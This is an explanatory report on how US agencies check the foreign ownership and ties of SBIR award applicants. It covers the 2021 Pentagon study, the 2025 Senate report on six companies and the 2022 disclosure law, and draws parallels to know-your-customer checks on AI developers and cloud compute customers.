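# Verifying the Ownership and Foreign Ties of AI Developers and Cloud Customers: Lessons from SBIR Awards

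## What are SBIR awards, and what counts as a foreign tie?

The US government's Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) program pays small companies to do research and development. Congress created it in 1982 and added a sister program, Small Business Technology Transfer (STTR), in 1992 for small companies that carry out a project with a university or another research institution. The two programs share most of their rules, and "SBIR" commonly refers to both.

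The program has since become a security concern as well as an economic one. In April 2021, a study for the Pentagon described how firms and researchers with SBIR funding had ended up working with organizations that support China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). A 2022 law required applicants to disclose their foreign ties and agencies to check them. A foreign tie is any ownership, financial, employment, research or contractual connection to a foreign government, organization or person. Many such ties are legal and harmless. Companies in the AI industry now face the same problem of finding these ties and working out which ones matter.

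### What the programs pay for

Federal agencies fund SBIR awards from their own research budgets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026), an agency that spends more than $100 million a year on research outside its own laboratories must set aside 3.2 percent of that money for SBIR. An agency that spends more than $1 billion must set aside a further 0.45 percent for STTR. Eleven agencies run SBIR programs: the Departments of Agriculture, Commerce, Defense, Education, Energy, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security and Transportation, plus the Environmental Protection Agency, NASA and the National Science Foundation. Six of them (Agriculture, Defense, Energy, Health and Human Services, NASA and the National Science Foundation) also run STTR. The Small Business Administration (SBA) writes the common rules,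 and each agency administers its own awards. Legal authority for both programs lapsed on September 30, 2025, and agencies made no new awards until a renewal became law on April 13, 2026. The renewal runs to September 2031.

In fiscal 2024 the agencies made more than 6,400 awards, according to *Small Business Research Programs* (November 2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. GAO uses the same main title for a series of reports, and the one from September 2026 puts the year's total at $4.4 billion, or a little under $700,000 per award. The Pentagon is the largest funder, at $2.3 billion, followed by Health and Human Services at $1.2 billion, according to the National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026). Between fiscal 2012 and 2023 the Pentagon made 34,704 awards to 6,093 companies,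 an average of between five and six each, so a mistake about one company can affect several awards.

SBIR awards come in three phases. Phase I pays for testing whether an idea is feasible. At the Pentagon, it provides about $150,000 over 12 months, and roughly one in five applications succeeds. Phase II pays for developing and testing the result, typically with $1 million over two years. In Phase III, the technology is put into use or brought to market without SBIR money. The company has to find an investor, a customer or another government budget, though a Pentagon office that needs the technology can buy it without a new competition.

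Agencies can exceed those typical sums, and need SBA's approval only above $323,090 in Phase I and $2,153,927 in Phase II, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) 101 Following Re-Authorization*. These thresholds rise with inflation, so older guides give lower figures, such as the $314,363 and $2,095,748 from October 2024 in SBA's *About SBIR and STTR*. The 2026 renewal also lets the larger agencies make "strategic breakthrough" awards of up to $30 million. To get one, a company must already have had a Phase II award and must match the sum with new private capital or with federal money from outside the program.

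### Why small research firms attract foreign states

SBIR companies work on early-stage technology, some of which later becomes important. The National Academies credit the program with contributing to the early success of Qualcomm, BBN Technologies and Anduril. Less famous winners work as subcontractors to large defense contractors, which build the winners' technology into bigger systems. This subcontracting is hard for outsiders to observe, and even a committee that set out to study it had difficulty.

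The companies also tend to be short of money by design, since one of the program's purposes, in the wording of SBA's *Policy Directives*, is to bring in "emerging and undercapitalized" firms. A company with a working prototype and no funding for Phase III has a strong reason to talk to an investor and little reason to ask where the investor's money comes from. Investors can easily find such companies because SBA publishes its awards database online.

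Officials at the National Science Foundation told GAO that they do not assess every applicant's cybersecurity because the applicants are small, new companies with few electronic systems to protect. GAO disagreed in *Small Business Research Programs* (January 2026), warning that without such checks the foundation is more likely to fund companies that are vulnerable to attack. Both can be right about the same company, since a ten-person company may have only one server and keep its research there.

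US officials worry about more than theft. The Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs* (2025) lists espionage and intellectual property theft alongside direct and indirect investment, subsidies, company acquisitions, forced technology transfer and talent programs (state-sponsored schemes to recruit experts abroad). Many of these methods are, or can look like, ordinary business. In July 2024 US intelligence agencies warned that foreign actors could target emerging technology companies for their proprietary data. Such warnings describe motives and methods but do not measure how much technology SBIR firms have lost.

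### The program's own ownership rule

Under section 121.702 of title 13 in the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR's *What size and eligibility standards are applicable to the SBIR and STTR programs?*), US citizens or permanent residents must directly own and control more than 50 percent of an SBIR company, either themselves or through other small businesses that they own in the same way. Native American tribes and certain related bodies also qualify as owners. GAO's January 2026 report describes the threshold slightly differently, as "at least 50 percent" American ownership.

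A company owned equally by an American and a foreign investor would pass under GAO's wording but fails under the regulation. Some confusion may come from an older version of the rule, which required at least 51 percent American ownership. SBA (2012) judged that too restrictive when it rewrote the regulation, so a company with 50.5 percent American ownership, which would have failed under the old rule, now passes.

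Agencies may also open their SBIR awards (but not STTR awards) to companies when several venture capital firms, hedge funds or private equity firms together own more than half of the company. No single fund may hold a majority unless it is an American-owned small business. Each fund must have a place of business in the United States and be organized under US law, but these conditions do not restrict the nationality of the fund's investors.

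SBA counts shares on a "fully diluted" basis, as if everyone with a right to acquire shares had already used it. Suppose an American founder holds 60 of a company's 100 shares. A foreign investor holds the other 40 and has made a loan that it can convert into 30 new shares. The founder owns 60 percent of the existing shares, but SBA calculates the founder's stake as 60 ÷ (100 + 30), or about 46 percent, which makes the company ineligible. This lets SBA catch a common way of postponing a change of ownership until after an award.

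The rule allows foreign investors to hold a minority stake, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Under the percentage test, it makes no difference whether the holder of 49 percent is a Canadian pension fund or a company set up by a foreign defense ministry. The test applies at the time of each Phase I or Phase II award, so it doesn't capture later changes in a company's investors, which may happen within the year.

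### Four foreign ties at one company

Quillback Sensors, an invented company, has 40 employees and wants an SBIR award to develop an infrared detector. Its American founder owns 90 percent of the shares, so it easily meets the ownership rule. But it also has four foreign ties, which a percentage test misses.

An investor abroad holds the other 10 percent. This is *ownership*, meaning a claim on part of the company's profits and, usually, a vote. The founder can outvote this investor on everything, but the stake may still let the investor sit in on meetings and get regular reports on the detector's progress.

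*Control* is the power to make a company's decisions or to block them. A foreign lender that owns no shares still has control if its loan agreement lets it block the appointment of a chief executive, the sale of any product line and the entry of new investors. Under SBA's size rules, this power counts even if nobody uses it. Lenders also routinely forbid borrowers to take on more debt, but that restriction protects the loan without giving the lender control. A reviewer has to read the contract to tell whether a lender's veto gives it control.

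Quillback's largest customer buys a third of its output and supplies a foreign army. The customer has no vote or veto, but it has *influence*, the ability to sway decisions that belong to someone else. Quillback would lose a third of its revenue without this customer, so it will listen when the customer asks for a tour of the laboratory or detectors with longer range. SBA's rules recognize this kind of dependence only when a company gets 70 percent or more of its receipts from one source. The sales would matter even if the customer never asked for anything, because the detectors may reach the army.

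Finally, the chief scientist holds a second post at a university abroad. This is an *affiliation*, a person's or company's standing connection to another institution. It gives the university no say in how Quillback is run, but the scientist knows how the detector works and owes time, and perhaps research results, to both employers. GAO's November 2026 report describes a similar real case that agencies identified as a foreign risk, in which a researcher was also a professor in China.

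"Affiliation" has a narrower meaning in SBA's size rules, where two companies are affiliates if one can control the other or a third party can control both. SBA uses this test to count employees, because a company and its affiliates may have no more than 500 in total. The chief scientist's university is not an affiliate of Quillback under this test, but the scientist's post there counts as a "foreign affiliation" in the disclosure rules and in most writing on research security.

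US defense officials assess foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) as a single issue when they decide whether a company may do sensitive work. They ask whether a foreign interest can direct or sway the company's decisions. Quillback's lender plainly raises that concern. The chief scientist raises a different one, because one person can take technology abroad even if Americans make all the company's decisions.

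### Self-certification, disclosure and verification

An agency can learn about these ties in three ways, which differ in how much it has to take on trust.

Self-certification is a company's own statement that it meets a rule. SBIR applicants certify their own size and ownership, and eCFR's *Size and Eligibility Requirements for the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR)* lets the official in charge of an award accept the certification as true unless a written protest or other credible information casts doubt on it. Quillback can therefore truthfully certify that it qualifies without telling the agency anything about the lender, the customer or the scientist.

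Disclosure means reporting facts for someone else to assess. Since May 2023, SBIR applicants have filled in a standard form about their foreign relationships. Among other things, they state whether they take part in a malign foreign talent recruitment program (the term in US law for talent programs it treats as harmful), whether they have outside investors, and whether they have a parent company, joint venture or subsidiary based in or funded from a foreign country of concern. Those countries are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and any other country the Secretary of State designates. A "yes" does not in itself disqualify an applicant. SBA advises agencies to tell applicants this, which is good advice because fewer people would answer honestly if doing so led automatically to rejection.

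An applicant filling in a form may lie or may not know the answer. Quillback's founder can name the fund that holds 10 percent of the shares and have no idea who put money into the fund. Verification is the step in which someone other than the applicant compares the answers with independent sources, such as patent records, commercial databases and, at some agencies, counterintelligence files. The whole process of checking what an applicant or customer says before dealing with it is usually called due diligence. Another of GAO's examples, in which a company failed to disclose that it maintained a business entity abroad, shows why this is needed. Even a diligent reviewer may miss some ties. The scientist's second post may well appear on a university web page, but the loan agreement is a private contract and may not appear anywhere.

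SBIR's records give some idea of what happens when an agency requires information but does little to check it. Companies must report to SBA what they have sold as a result of past awards, a far less sensitive subject than a founder's foreign backers. GAO reported in September 2026 that for awards made from fiscal 2019 to 2024, companies had submitted the required data for fewer than half of their earlier awards. SBA officials said that even if more companies reported, they would not consider the data reliable enough unless someone validated it.

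### Why AI companies face the same question

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level. A compute provider is a company that rents out the chips used to train and run AI models, usually through the cloud. The most important check for a compute provider is the know-your-customer (KYC) check, a duty first developed in banking. It requires the seller to identify the customer and its beneficial owners, both before the business relationship begins and while it lasts. A beneficial owner is a person who ultimately owns or controls a company, even if other names appear on its documents.

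A government wants to keep foreign militaries from obtaining an SBIR company's research results, a frontier AI developer's trained models and knowledge of how to make them, or the use of a compute provider's chips. With an SBIR company, the main concern is the company's own ownership and foreign ties, and with a compute provider it is those of its customers. Both concerns apply to a frontier developer that sells access to its models.

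## What did the Pentagon's 2021 study find?

In April 2021, two groups working for the Pentagon, the Protecting the National Security Innovation Base Study Group and the OSE/Factor 8 Program, produced *Survey of PRC State-Sponsored Technology Transfers Affecting SBIR Programs: A DoD Case Study* (PRC stands for the People's Republic of China and DoD for the Department of Defense). They used a few case studies and concluded that the SBIR program had no adequate way of noticing companies' ties to China's military. They did not estimate how common such ties are, although politicians have often cited the study as if they had.

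### How the authors chose their cases

Jeffrey Stoff oversaw the study while working at the Defense Department and later described it to a congressional commission. Stoff (2022), in *Reassessing Threats to US Innovation Posed by China*, called it a "small, pilot effort" to document risks and recommend remedies. The team looked for cases involving organizations that directly or indirectly support China's defense research and industry. Limited resources restricted how many cases the team could include and how much it could research each one.

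Accounts differ on the number of cases. The Wall Street Journal, which saw the study in May 2022, counted eight, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *Pentagon's China Warning Prompts Calls To Vet US Funding of Startups*. The innovation analyst Robin Gaster counts seven, plus two "ancillary" ones, and gives the names of the two groups in *Analysis of May 2025 Senate Small Business Committee Report on Chinese Influence* (Gaster, 2025). The counts probably differ because the two readers disagreed on what to treat as a separate case.

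The Pentagon did not publish the study. The Washington Times (2022) asked for it that September, but neither the Pentagon nor the office of Senator Joni Ernst, who was publicizing its findings, would provide it. A copy has since appeared online, and Ernst and Moolenaar (2025) link to it in a letter to the Pentagon. But many people first learned of the study from summaries by politicians who wanted to change the program.

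### Six pathways to China

Gaster objects to how senators have used the study but considers its framework valuable, and lists the six pathways that its authors identified.

In one pattern the study describes, a Chinese talent program recruits a key employee of an SBIR company. The employee moves to China but keeps doing research with officers of the old company. The study's example is a former researcher at Lynntech, which has many SBIR awards. The facts of that case are now in dispute.

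Founders can also dissolve the American company, return to China under a recruitment program and continue their research at an institution that supports Chinese defense work. Ernst gave an example in 2022 that seems to fit, though she named nobody. She said the Chinese government recruited a research team that had four grants to develop drone and spacecraft technology, and that the team now works for institutions affiliated with China's defense agency. She also said that similar transfers had taken place in research on biohazard detectors, solar energy and pharmaceuticals.

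Other companies stay in business but set up a subsidiary in China. Some later close their American operations, leaving only the subsidiary, and take investment from the Chinese government.

A fourth pathway is venture capital. Stoff reports that Chinese investors, including state-owned enterprises, put money into SBIR companies, but he names no company. Such investment creates a risk of foreign ownership, control or influence.

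SBIR companies may also work with, or sell to, Chinese organizations that support the defense industry. In one case, a company that had won several SBIR contracts from the Pentagon set up another firm in China based on the same technologies. Stoff writes that this firm has "reportedly" worked on wheeled combat vehicles with a subsidiary of China North Industries Group (NORINCO), one of China's largest arms makers. Stoff does not name the SBIR company or say what its technology was.

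The last pathway requires no contact with any company. Chinese researchers have published detailed analyses of the US Navy's SBIR programs over time. These identify which technologies the Pentagon cares about and list the companies that receive the most money. Much of this work can be done with the SBA's public awards database, and the lists would also help anyone trying to recruit engineers.

### Why the program missed them

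Stoff concludes that the Pentagon relied mainly on applicants' self-certifications. It had no standard, department-wide way to check companies for security risks before an award or monitor them afterwards. *Letter to The U.S. Department of Defense about Concerns Regarding Foreign Exploitation* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), which three House committees sent that February, quotes the study as finding that the programs "currently lack capabilities to conduct adequate due diligence" on applicants.

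Most of the six pathways don't require anyone to lie on a form. A founder can truthfully certify that the company is American-owned, win an award, and leave for China two years later. A Chinese state-owned fund can buy 20 percent of a company without affecting its eligibility. A company also doesn't have to certify anything about an engineer who resigned last year.

The study recommended a two-step review, according to the Journal's account. A first check would identify companies of potential concern, and only those would be examined in more detail. This makes sense in a program that makes thousands of awards a year, most of them to companies with no worrying ties. But a single check before the award would miss a founder who leaves two years later, and no check on applicants can stop Chinese analysts from reading public records.

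The detailed examination also takes skills that few SBIR offices have. Stoff argues that much of the necessary information is public, in Chinese-language company registries, securities filings and shareholder lists, but that US agencies rarely use it. The English versions of Chinese websites can also mislead reviewers. The University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, which a Chinese defense agency helps to manage, lists one laboratory on the English version of a web page and nine on the Chinese version. The one on the English page is described there as a center for communications technology, but one of its Chinese names identifies it as a national defense laboratory for protecting tactical communications from interference. An American reviewer who read only the English page would probably not see a military connection.

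The Pentagon offered a different explanation, telling The Washington Times that the companies were vulnerable because they were short of money. "If DoD won't fund them, another country likely will," it said. It added that none of the technology was classified and that it had already imposed controls, including disclosure requirements. Stricter checks and more funding can work together, but they conflict when an agency rejects a company over a minor foreign tie and leaves it looking for another investor. The study's few cases don't show how often that would happen.

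### How far a handful of cases can reach

Ernst quoted the study as concluding that "China, not the U.S., is the ultimate beneficiary" of Pentagon and other federal research spending. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had benefited more than the United States in "nearly all cases" examined. It also reported the authors' caution that the sample was small and that their methods needed review. Some later accounts also included the caution. For example, C4ISRNET's *Congress reauthorizes DoD innovation grants with new China safeguards* mentions the small sample. The House committees omitted the caution and wrote that China appeared to have become "one of the largest beneficiaries of these programs."

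How the study's cases were chosen matters more here than how many there were. The study selected companies with connections to organizations that support China's military, so it is unsurprising that China came out ahead in nearly all of them. These cases therefore can't show how common that outcome is among SBIR awards in general. Determining which country benefited more from SBIR overall would also require estimating what the United States gained from all the other awards.

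The study is therefore compatible with very different rates, and nothing in it helps to choose between them. Between fiscal 2012 and 2023, 6,093 companies won Pentagon awards. If the study found every problem company, the total would be nine, or about 0.15 percent. If it found only one in every hundred, the total would be 900, or about 15 percent. The lower rate would justify a small office that looks into tips, while the higher one would call the whole program into question.

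In the cases that Stoff describes, the Pentagon paid American companies, and what reached China was usually a person, a technology or a business, often after the award. The House committees wrote that SBIR funds were "being funneled to foreign adversaries," which suggests instead that the money itself went to China. Timing determines which remedy could have worked. Stoff gives no dates for the company whose Chinese sister firm worked with NORINCO's subsidiary. If the Chinese firm already existed when the Pentagon made one of its several awards to the company, a check before that award might have found it. If it was founded after the awards, only monitoring or a condition in the contract would have helped.

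The other is legality. Ernst and Moolenaar write that the Chinese Communist Party infiltrated the program "to steal U.S. taxpayer-funded technology." But Stoff told the commission that most of the threats in the testimony, which included the SBIR cases, were neither crimes nor espionage under US law. People can generally take jobs abroad, and companies can open subsidiaries there, if they comply with export controls and their contracts. William Hannas, a former senior CIA officer now at Georgetown University, told senators in 2025 that such transfers are "easy to spot but hard to counter" because companies and officials often confuse what is legal with what is in the US interest (*Dr. William Hannas testimony before Senate Small Business Committee*). The government therefore has good reason to consider legal conduct when it decides whom to fund, but calling that conduct theft accuses people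 of a crime that the study did not establish.

### The separate finding about talent programs

Stoff's testimony also cites other studies for the Pentagon, which identified more than 300 recruits of Chinese talent programs who claimed to have worked on Pentagon-funded research. That number is much larger than the SBIR study's figure and is easy to attribute to it by mistake. The other studies dealt mainly with academic research grants. About two-thirds of the recruits were graduate students, postdoctoral researchers or visiting scholars, and the rest had led or co-led the projects.

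Nearly all of the 300 had held positions at Chinese organizations that support defense research or had worked with scientists connected to China's defense industry. Many of the full-time American professors among them had left their Chinese commitments off grant applications, though the rules at the time may not always have required disclosure. After talking to the responsible Pentagon offices, Stoff and colleagues concluded that probably very few of the concerns involved crimes.

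Stoff acknowledges that only a small fraction of grants were affected, but argues that this fraction understates the problem. The studies covered only some of the Pentagon offices that fund universities, and a professor who runs grants for a decade trains many students, some of whom now work on Chinese defense programs though they never joined a talent program. Both points are reasonable, but they concern universities, where training students is part of the job. The figure of 300 doesn't measure how many SBIR companies have lost an engineer to a talent program.

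### The Senate report on the largest winners

In May 2025, Ernst, by then chair of the Senate Small Business Committee, released the committee majority's report, *Critical American Technology Vulnerable to China* (2025). It examined the 25 companies that won the most SBIR and STTR awards from the Pentagon between fiscal 2010 and 2023, a total of 7,251 awards worth $3.23 billion. In an accompanying letter, Ernst (2025) wrote that six of the 25 had "concerning ties" to the Chinese Communist Party: Triton Systems, Luna Innovations, Lynntech, TDA Research, NanoSonic and Kitware. These six received nearly $180 million from the Pentagon's programs in 2023 and 2024.

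Unlike the 2021 study, the committee started with a defined group of companies and then looked for ties, so it could report a share, which was six in 25, or 24 percent. That share is hard to interpret because the 25 companies averaged 290 awards each, which gave them many chances to pick up a Chinese connection. Suppose that every award carried an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a connection. The chance that a company with 290 awards would have at least one is 1 − 0.999²⁹⁰, or about 25 percent, which is almost the same as the committee's figure. A company with two awards would have a chance of 0.2 percent, even though each of its awards was just as risky.

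Ernst used the finding to argue against companies with hundreds of awards, which she calls "SBIR mills." At a July 2025 hearing, recorded in the Senate Small Business Committee's *Innovation in the Crosshairs* (2026), she said that the six had "clear links to China" and that her INNOVATE Act would direct money toward companies that build and sell their technology in the United States. To show that big winners are riskier, the committee would have needed to search just as hard among small winners. Gaster points out that the report has no such data, but offers none for the suggestion that small, poorly funded companies are probably more vulnerable.

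The Small Business Technology Council, a trade group, published Gaster's rebuttal in October 2025. Gaster concludes, largely from the companies' own statements, that there is no evidence that any of the six companies transferred SBIR-funded technology to China. Both sides have a stake in the result, so the individual claims need checking.

### Lynntech

Lynntech is the only one of the six that also appears in the 2021 study. According to Gaster, the study claimed that a Lynntech researcher had returned to China, had been selected by a talent program, and still collaborated with a senior colleague at Lynntech. It concluded that this "runs the risk" of passing technology or know-how to the Chinese state, but did not allege that Lynntech had done anything wrong.

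No one disputes that the researcher returned to China, but Lynntech's timeline weakens the apparent link between that move and the company. The researcher, a Chinese national with a US green card, worked at Lynntech for two and a half years, left in April 2011, and then spent more than six years at two American universities before moving to China. Anything the researcher took along could have come from those universities, or from an earlier job at a US national laboratory, as easily as from Lynntech.

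Gaster does not address the talent program directly. In the rebuttal's conclusion, Gaster counts "zero cases" in which such a program recruited a key employee from an SBIR company, which is defensible only if "from" means directly from the company's payroll. Earlier, Gaster says five of the study's six pathways are absent from the Lynntech case, which implies the sixth is present.

The two accounts conflict over the collaboration. After the Senate report came out, Lynntech audited its computer systems and found no communication between the researcher and any current employee. Gaster makes the broader claim that Lynntech had no communication with the researcher after 2011. An audit of company systems would not cover private email, and one limited to current employees would miss a senior colleague who had since left. According to Gaster, the study did not specify what the collaboration consisted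 of. If it was scientific, joint publications would be the obvious evidence to look for, but Gaster cites no search for them.

Gaster also reports that the FBI and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency told Lynntech they had found no national security concerns about the company or its staff. This is the best evidence in Lynntech's favor because it comes from outside agencies, although it became public through the company. On balance, the case against Lynntech looks weak. It shows that someone who once worked there later moved to China, but the one claim that would implicate Lynntech remains unproven.

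### Triton Systems

Triton is among the program's biggest winners. Its entry in the government's awards database, *Triton Systems, Inc*, shows that the company has 126 employees and has won 642 Phase I and 302 Phase II awards since 1993, worth about $397 million. The Senate committee raised three concerns about Triton.

The first was a board seat. In 2020 Triton's chief executive at the time became a director of CITIC Capital Acquisition, which Bloomberg Government's *Senator Flags China Ties in Program to Aid Defense Startups* (2025) describes as a Chinese state-backed investment vehicle. Gaster replies that it was an American company listed on the New York Stock Exchange, that institutional investors held more than 80 percent of its shares and that the chief executive was an "independent" director. Under the exchange's rules, an independent director has no material relationship with the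 company other than the board seat. A director can meet that test regardless of who set the company up or whom its sponsor answers to, and institutional investors can be state-owned. Gaster adds that the company later merged with an American one, and that the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for security risks, decided that it did not need to review the deal, but the merger is a separate matter from the directorship. If the sponsor was backed by the Chinese state, the board seat was a real foreign tie, but nobody has shown that any Triton technology passed through it.

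The second concern was FRX Polymers, a Triton spinoff that makes flame retardants. The committee said that FRX had taken money from CITIC Capital and started a joint venture with a Chinese company in 2019. Gaster answers that FRX sells only commercial products, that Triton never gave it technology from SBIR projects and that the supposed joint venture was a sales agreement. However, the committee cites an FRX announcement, in whose title FRX and a Chinese company, Yoo Point, "jointly develop" a product containing FRX's flame retardant. If this is the agreement Gaster means, it covered more than sales, even if the companies never formed a joint venture. Gaster does not deny the investment from CITIC Capital, yet counts "zero cases" of Chinese venture funding among the six firms. That count is correct only if a spinoff's investors don't matter, which depends on whether FRX's technology came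 out of SBIR work. The only evidence that it didn't is Triton's own statement.

The committee's third concern involved a much more remote connection. In 2001 Triton spun off a biotechnology business, which became Aduro Biotech through a merger in 2008. Aduro merged with Chinook in 2020, and Chinook then formed a joint venture with a Chinese company. Gaster says that Triton had sold all its Aduro shares before the 2020 merger and that Aduro was by then working on a completely different cancer treatment from Triton's original one. If so, Triton had no connection with the Chinese venture. The share sale should be easy to confirm from financial records. To support its concern, the committee would also have had to show that some SBIR technology survived two mergers and a change of product.

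Triton also says it regularly files the government's form on foreign interests and volunteers further information to the Air Force office that screens for foreign ties, and that officials have raised no concerns. So the government may well have known about some of these connections and judged them acceptable. If so, they reflect a disagreement about standards more than a failure of detection.

### The other four companies

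The claims about the remaining companies are narrower, at least as Gaster restates them.

| Company | The committee's claim | Gaster's answer, based on the companies' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Luna Innovations | It has an agent and technical service center in Guangdong, run as a joint venture. | The center services Luna's products in the Pacific region and does no research. |
| TDA Research | It did joint research with Sinopec, a Chinese company. | It tested carbon-capture equipment at a Sinopec plant in 2019. The Department of Energy paid for the project outside SBIR, and Sinopec received only data that is now public. |
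| Kitware | It sold products to two Chinese universities with defense connections and did joint research at another. | The universities were never customers. An employee discussed free software with them on a personal trip, and the research was an employee's outside work, which Kitware reviewed. |
| NanoSonic | Chinese researchers with funding from Chinese institutes worked on one of its STTR projects. | One student at Pennsylvania State University had received earlier awards from Chinese organizations. The work was fundamental research without export-controlled technology. |

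According to the companies, federal officials knew about the Chinese connection in two of these cases and allowed it. The Department of Energy reviewed and approved TDA's test at the Sinopec plant, and the officials in charge of NanoSonic's project waived its restrictions on foreign nationals so that the student could take part. Better disclosure would not have changed either decision. Disclosure would be only a first step with Luna's service center, because an official who learned of it would still have to find out what the technicians in Guangdong can see when they open up one of Luna's products.

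## What must applicants disclose under the 2022 law?

The US *SBIR and STTR Extension Act of 2022* became law on September 30, 2022, the day the programs would otherwise have expired. Section 4 sets out what applicants must report in each proposal. It also gave every agency with an SBIR program 270 days to set up a due diligence program, unless the agency already had one.

### The disclosure form

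The Act lists seven things that applicants must disclose. SBA turned them into a template with eight questions in *Small Business Innovation Research Program and Small Business Technology Transfer Program Policy* (2023). In shortened form, they are:

1. Is any owner or covered individual party to a malign foreign talent recruitment program?
2. Does the company have a parent company, joint venture or subsidiary that is based in a foreign country of concern or receives funding from one?
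3. Does it have a current or pending contract, debt or other business arrangement with a foreign state's enterprise or with any other foreign entity?
4. Is it wholly owned in a foreign country?
5. Does it have venture capital or institutional investors? If so, does anyone who leads such an investor have an affiliation with a country of concern?
6. Has it licensed, sold or transferred technology or intellectual property to a country of concern in the past five years?
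7. Is it related to any business entity outside the United States?
8. Does any owner, officer or covered individual have an affiliation with a research institution in a country of concern?

An applicant that answers "yes" must usually give names and details. A covered individual is someone who contributes substantively to the project's scientific work and whom the agency designates as covered, so each agency decides which of these contributors the questions cover. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), for example, covers all key personnel named in the application, according to its *SBIR Disclosure of Foreign Relationships and Cybersecurity Practices Form* (2026).

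Questions 3 and 7 are the broadest because they apply to every foreign country. Read literally, question 3 covers a contract with a Canadian distributor. SBTC, the small-business trade group that later published Gaster's rebuttal, asked in its *2022 SBIR/STTR Extension Act of 2022 Guidebook* (2022) whether a purchase order with a foreign supplier, or even a letter of intent, would count. It advised companies to disclose when in doubt. That is sensible advice for any one company, but it leaves reviewers with many harmless answers to sort through.

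Question 1 is narrower than the Act, which covers any talent program of a country of concern, while the form covers only "malign" ones. A malign program must offer a reward, which can be as little as an honorary title, in exchange for something harmful, such as passing on intellectual property without permission or hiding the arrangement from an employer. It must also have a sponsor in a country of concern, or else the program or its sponsor must appear on a US government list. SBA described its changes to the statutory wording as "minor clarifying edits," but limiting the question to malign programs lets a scientist in an ordinary Chinese talent program answer "no." It also leaves applicants to decide whether a contract meets a complicated legal definition.

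Question 5 allows a third answer, "unable to determine," about the people who lead an investment fund. An applicant that chooses it must name the fund and state the size of the fund's stake. But the question doesn't cover the fund's investors. It also doesn't cover every manager in a country of concern, because the form defines an affiliation as a position with a foreign government or a government-owned body. A private businessperson in Beijing with no such position would not count. The form doesn't require a full list of shareholders, so a foreign individual who owns 20 percent of a company might not appear on it.

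Agencies collect the form at different times. The Pentagon disqualifies any proposal that arrives without it, while the National Institutes of Health requires its *SBIR STTR Foreign Disclosure Form* only when staff ask an applicant for it. Agencies may also require a company to certify its answers. NOAA requires an officer's signature and warns that even a negligent misstatement can lead to penalties, including fines, prison, triple damages and a ban on federal contracts.

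### What agencies must check

The Act requires agencies to assess four areas: cybersecurity, patents, employees and foreign ownership. AFWERX, the Air Force's innovation office, gives examples of how it does this in its *RGI Risk-Based Analysis Program*. For cybersecurity, its reviewers look at a company's score from a commercial rating service and any past breaches. They also check whether the company or its key people have filed patents abroad or transferred them there, and whether employees' foreign connections pose a risk. For ownership, they ask whether a foreign owner could influence important decisions or gain access to important intellectual property.

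The Act's ownership category includes the debts, shareholdings and guarantees of both the company and its employees. The form has no question about employees' personal debts, so agencies have to find out about those another way.

Agencies must also use public sources and analytical tools to look for information that applicants should have disclosed but didn't. This requirement responds to the 2021 study's criticism of self-certification. The Act allows a "risk-based approach," so an agency can examine some companies more closely than others.

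An agency may ask for copies of a company's agreements with foreign entities from the previous five years, but only for arrangements that the company has disclosed. If an applicant hides a loan, the agency must discover it by other means before it can ask about the terms.

An agency may use up to 2 percent of its SBIR funds to pay for the checks, which at the Pentagon comes to at most about $46 million a year. This money comes out of the budget for awards, so screening leaves less for research. Permission to spend it ended in September 2025, and Congress's *Small Business Innovation and Economic Security Act* (2026) extended it to September 2031. SBA was to advise agencies on how to do the checks, and it issued 12 best practices in March 2023, according to GAO.

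### Changes after an award

Section 5 of the Act requires companies to report regularly during an award. They must report any change to their disclosures, and any material misstatement or change in ownership or structure that threatens national security. Companies with awards from the health agencies do this by submitting an updated form, according to NIH's *Notice of Information*.

This duty deals with part of the timing problem in the 2021 study. If a Chinese fund invests halfway through a two-year Phase II project, the company must report it. But the duty ends when the award does, so a founder who moves to China a month after that does not have to report the move.

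A company must repay the whole award if it made a material misstatement that the agency considers a risk to national security. It must also repay if its ownership, structure or circumstances change in a way that the agency considers such a risk. Under the second rule, a company that sells shares to a foreign investor could have to repay the whole award even if it has been honest and reports the sale promptly.

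SBTC objected that admitting a past mistake gives the agency grounds to reclaim a company's award money, and that the law offers no amnesty. This slightly overstates the risk, because the agency must also find that the misstatement threatens national security. But a small company that has already spent $1 million on salaries and equipment still has a strong reason not to report an error that nobody has noticed.

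### The two-part bar on awards

The Act forbids an award only when an agency finds both a listed tie to a country of concern and a specific problem with it. There are three listed ties:

- An owner or covered individual is party to a malign foreign talent recruitment program.
- The company has a business entity, parent company or subsidiary in a country of concern.
- An owner or covered individual has an affiliation with a research institution there.

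The agency must then find that at least one of these conditions holds:

- The tie interferes with the work that the agency is funding.
- It duplicates work that the agency supports.
- It raises concerns about conflicts of interest.
- The company did not properly disclose it.
- It violates federal law or the agency's terms.
- It poses a risk to national security.

A company with a Chinese subsidiary can therefore win an award if it reports the subsidiary and the agency finds nothing else wrong. If it leaves the subsidiary off the form, that omission is enough to disqualify it. Nondisclosure is usually the easiest of the six conditions to establish, since a reviewer needs only the form and a reliable record of the subsidiary. Reviewers can disagree more about conflicts of interest or duplication, and SBTC complained that the law left such terms undefined. The disclosure condition doesn't mention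 intent, so an honest oversight could count.

The listed ties don't include loans, minority investments or foreign customers. A company must disclose many of these, but hiding one triggers this bar only if the company also has a listed tie. Agencies can still reject a company without a listed tie on other grounds, because this bar only covers cases where they must reject the company. The 2026 law removed the second half of the test.

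### How the Pentagon reviewed applicants

The Department of Defense's *Defense Small Business Innovation Research and Small Business Technology Transfer Due Diligence*, a memorandum of May 13, 2024, set minimum standards for the Army, Navy, Air Force and the department's other components. The standards applied until a new program replaced them, according to AFWERX's *Foreign Risk Evaluation (FRE) Program*.

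Every applicant submitted the disclosure form. While technical experts judged the proposals, the Air Force's Office of Commercial and Economic Analysis searched public records and commercial databases on behalf of all components for signs of risk in the Act's four areas. The office did not receive the disclosure forms, so an applicant's answers could not influence its findings. But it also could not follow up on an honest answer, such as the name of a foreign investor.

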